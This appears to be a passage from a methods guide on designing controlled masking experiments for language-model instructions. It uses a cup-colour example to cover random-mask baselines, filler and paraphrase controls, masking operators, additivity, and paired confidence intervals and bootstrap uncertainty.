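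The wording of the instruction also mattered. On short reviews, attention's win rate with GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts. ICE masks only the text that the model has to classify, never the instruction, so its results are not direct evidence about masking instruction tokens.

### What random masks cannot show

A random comparison mask tests whether the chosen tokens matter more than other tokens in the same input, not whether they matter at all. If every word of an instruction were equally necessary, masking the chosen words would affect the output about as much as masking random ones, even though losing any of them would ruin the answer.

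This problem is serious for short instructions, because random masks often hit decisive words. In the earlier single-deletion example, deleting "red" lowered the log-probability of "blue" by 0.69, while deleting one of the other six words lowered it by 0.53 on average, mostly because of "not". Subtracting this random baseline would leave only 0.16 for "red", although the model needs that word to identify the right cup.

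A short instruction also has few possible masks. A seven-word instruction has only seven one-word masks, so the p-value for even the most influential word cannot be below $1/7$, or about 0.14. Drawing 50 random words doesn't help, because the draws repeat the same seven. Testing many instructions increases statistical power, but random masks still destroy their meaning.

Matching the number of tokens can be unfair in other ways. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a medical abstract in which the top-ranked tokens repeated a drug's name and words such as "from" and "in". A random set had fewer repetitions, and the paper suggests that this variety can make random tokens more informative than top-ranked ones.

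Many tokens in long instructions may be unnecessary. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) reports that removing extra details about inputs and outputs barely changed the performance of three language models, although these details made up 44% of the tokens in the task definitions. A random mask would do little damage to such instructions but a lot of damage to a short one like "Name the cup that is not red", even at the same masking rate.

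Measuring the effect of a whole instruction requires baseline text from outside that instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) replaced instructions with token sequences sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They matched each replacement to the original instruction in its probability under the model and, roughly, in length. These replacements remove the request without leaving a row of blanks, though an instruction for another task may add a competing request.

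*Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* used two simpler replacements for the text in robot instructions. Random characters increased the number of tokens, while random words kept it the same. Using both helps an experimenter separate the effect of losing the request from the effect of changing the instruction's length.

### Further controls

Each of the following controls deals with a different explanation for the measured change.

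| Control | What the experimenter changes | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Masked filler | Hides irrelevant words added to the prompt | The reaction to the masking operator |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the request without changing it | Ordinary sensitivity to wording |
| Matched mask | Hides a similar word in a similar position | Effects of word class and position |
| Several masking rates | Hides fewer or more words | Dependence on one arbitrary rate |
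| Second operator | Changes what is left in place of the words | Dependence on one operator |
| Repeated unmasked runs | Nothing | Sampling noise |

**Filler.** The experimenter adds a sentence the task doesn't need, such as "The photo was taken on a Monday", and compares a run with it visible to a run with it masked. Liu recommends a visible control of this kind. At a length of 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on exam questions was 3.6 points lower with neutral filler masked than with it visible. Since the filler contained nothing useful, a loss of useful information can't explain the drop.

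The filler also has to be neutral. In Liu's retrieval task at 2,048 tokens, the same model lost an average of 0.03 in log-probability when no added statement gave a different code for the river, and 1.37 when one did. A sentence about a green cup would therefore be poor filler for the cup test.

If a replacement also shortens the input, the test needs a control for length. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced a model's earlier replies in a conversation with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original length. Across 264 conversations, the normalised task score rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, so the shorter context doesn't explain the improvement.

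Paraphrases are a useful comparison because a model may react to any change in wording, regardless of what the change means. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions for which gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter model changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

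Each paraphrase was matched to the targeted edit by the share of tokens changed, which matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

A control can also be so strict that it hides real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked that the method could detect an obvious one. When they asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed the answer more often than paraphrasing did, by 84 and 96 percentage points in two Llama models. Adding one year to the patient's age, which should not matter, had almost no effect beyond the paraphrasing baseline. They also warn that a paraphrase may subtly change the meaning, which would inflate the baseline, so failing to exceed it doesn't prove that the targeted edit had no effect.

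A good comparison for "red" would be another adjective nearby, which matches it in word class and position. The original instruction has no other adjective, but "Name the cup on the wooden table that is not red" adds "wooden", which is unnecessary if both cups are on that table. Some words, such as "not", have no such match.

Masking can favour some parts of the input because of their position. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models two passages with different answers, so the model's answer showed which passage it had used. They then replaced one token at a time with a pad token. With long passages, this method tended to rank tokens from the second passage higher even when the answer came from the first. The bias remained when they swapped the passages.

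A result may hold at only one masking rate. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on German texts, attention's win rate on GPT-2 rose from 47.2% when they kept a tenth of the tokens to 66.6% when they kept half. Repeating the test with a second masking operator is a similar check, and it is useful beyond language models. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explanation methods on deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed features.

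If the model samples its answers, two runs on the same prompt can differ. The experimenter can measure this variation by running the original, unmasked prompt several times. This control is weaker than a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues found effects larger than sampling noise in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effects of paraphrasing. Comparing log-probabilities for a fixed answer avoids sampling noise.

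### A complete design for the cups

Suppose an experimenter has 200 pictures, each showing two cups of different colours, and writes an instruction for each picture, such as "Name the cup that is not red". Every prompt also contains the filler sentence about Monday, which comes before the instruction in half of the prompts and after it in the other half, so that neither text is always closer to the answer.

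The experimenter records the model's original answer and measures how far its log-probability drops after each of four changes. Every change affects two words. These average drops are invented.

| Change | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction words masked | Name the cup that is … … | 2.1 |
| Filler words masked | The photo was taken on … … | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | Identify the cup which is not red | 0.2 |
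| Meaning-changing swap | Identify the cup that is not blue | 1.6 |

Masking two useless words causes a drop of 0.8, so the loss of "not red" probably doesn't account for the whole drop of 2.1. The difference of 1.3 is a first estimate of the effect of losing these particular words. The paraphrase causes a drop of only 0.2, which suggests that the model isn't highly sensitive to every change in wording.

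The swap lowers the log-probability by 1.4 more than the paraphrase does. Neither contains a placeholder, so this difference suggests that the model responds to the instruction's meaning. The experimenter should also check that "red" becomes more likely after the swap.

The values 1.3 and 1.4 are close, but they don't confirm each other, because one estimates the effect of missing words and the other estimates the effect of one particular new request.

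### Why subtraction can mislead

Subtracting 0.8 from 2.1 assumes that the two effects add. In log-probabilities, this means that two placeholders multiply the answer's probability by the same factor, $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$, whether or not the request is complete. The proportional reduction may be smaller when the model's probability is already divided among several cups, or larger when the placeholders interrupt the request.

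The experimenter can test part of this assumption with a request that is vague but natural, such as "Name one of the two cups". Suppose this change alone causes a drop of 0.7. If the effects are additive, masking the filler as well should bring the total drop to 1.5. If the total is only 1.1, the placeholders add just 0.4 when the request is vague, so subtracting 0.8 was too much. Subtracting 0.4 would give 1.7 instead of 1.3. The experimenter could then report both values as a rough range, since placeholders inside the instruction may act differently from placeholders in the filler.

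The choice of scale matters too. For one picture with an original probability of 0.90, log-probability drops of 2.1 for the instruction and 0.8 for the filler correspond to new probabilities of 0.11 and 0.40. The filler's effect is 38% of the instruction's in log-probability but 63% in probability. A statement such as "38% of the score was an artefact" would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

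A second operator can make the estimate more credible. Suppose an attention mask gives a drop of 1.5 for the instruction words and 0.1 for the filler, so its corrected score is 1.4. The first operator's corrected score is 1.3. The corrected scores differ by only 0.1, while the raw scores differ by 0.6. We would expect this if the operators differed mainly in their side effects.

### Uncertainty across items and draws

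An average drop would change if the experimenter had used other pictures and instructions. It would also change if random steps had turned out differently, such as the choice of words to mask. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a similar distinction between noise from the choice of test questions and noise from the model's varying answers. For $N$ items with $M$ random masks each, the standard error of the average drop is

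$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{draws}}^2}{N M}} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{items}}$ is the standard deviation between items and $\sigma_{\text{draws}}$ the standard deviation between masks of the same item. Suppose these are 1.0 and 1.5.

| Items | Masks per item | Masked runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
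| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.09 |

Drawing more masks reduces only the second term, so it can't make up for having few items. With 100 items, the standard error can't fall below 0.10.

Comparing two masks on the same items makes the result more precise, because items sensitive to one mask are often sensitive to the other. Suppose the drops for instruction words and filler both have a standard deviation of 2.0 across the 200 pictures, with a correlation of 0.8. Calculating the difference for each picture gives a 95% confidence interval of $1.3 \pm 0.18$. Treating the two sets of drops as unrelated would give $1.3 \pm 0.39$.

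Wang found large gains of this kind when comparing models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needed a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach significance, while a paired comparison with averaged answers needed only 2 to 4 points.

Several masks or paraphrases of one instruction count as a single independent item, so twenty pictures with ten masks each give 200 masked runs but only 20 independent items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, keeping all paraphrases of each question together. Li and colleagues do the same with whole conversations. Both use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original items with replacement and recalculates the average for each. The spread of those averages gives the confidence interval.

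Testing many words also produces false positives. With 120 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about six would appear significant even if no word had any effect. Yang and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to 120 tests of edits to medical texts, and only five showed a larger effect than paraphrasing.

A non-significant result is not enough to show that a word has no meaningful influence, because a small or noisy test can miss a real effect. In an equivalence test, the experimenter sets a limit in advance, such as a drop of 0.1, and concludes that the word has no meaningful influence only if the whole confidence interval for the drop lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

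### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge a masking result:

- the exact operator, including what happens to positions and attention, and the results with a second one
- which tokens were masked, at what rates, and examples of the masked instructions
- the measure of change, and whether the answer stayed fixed
- the raw drops for the target mask and for every control, as well as the differences
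- how the comparison masks, filler, paraphrases and substitutes were chosen and matched
- the number of independent items, the number of draws per item, and paired confidence intervals
- the number of tests, any correction for it, and any limit set in advance for a negligible effect
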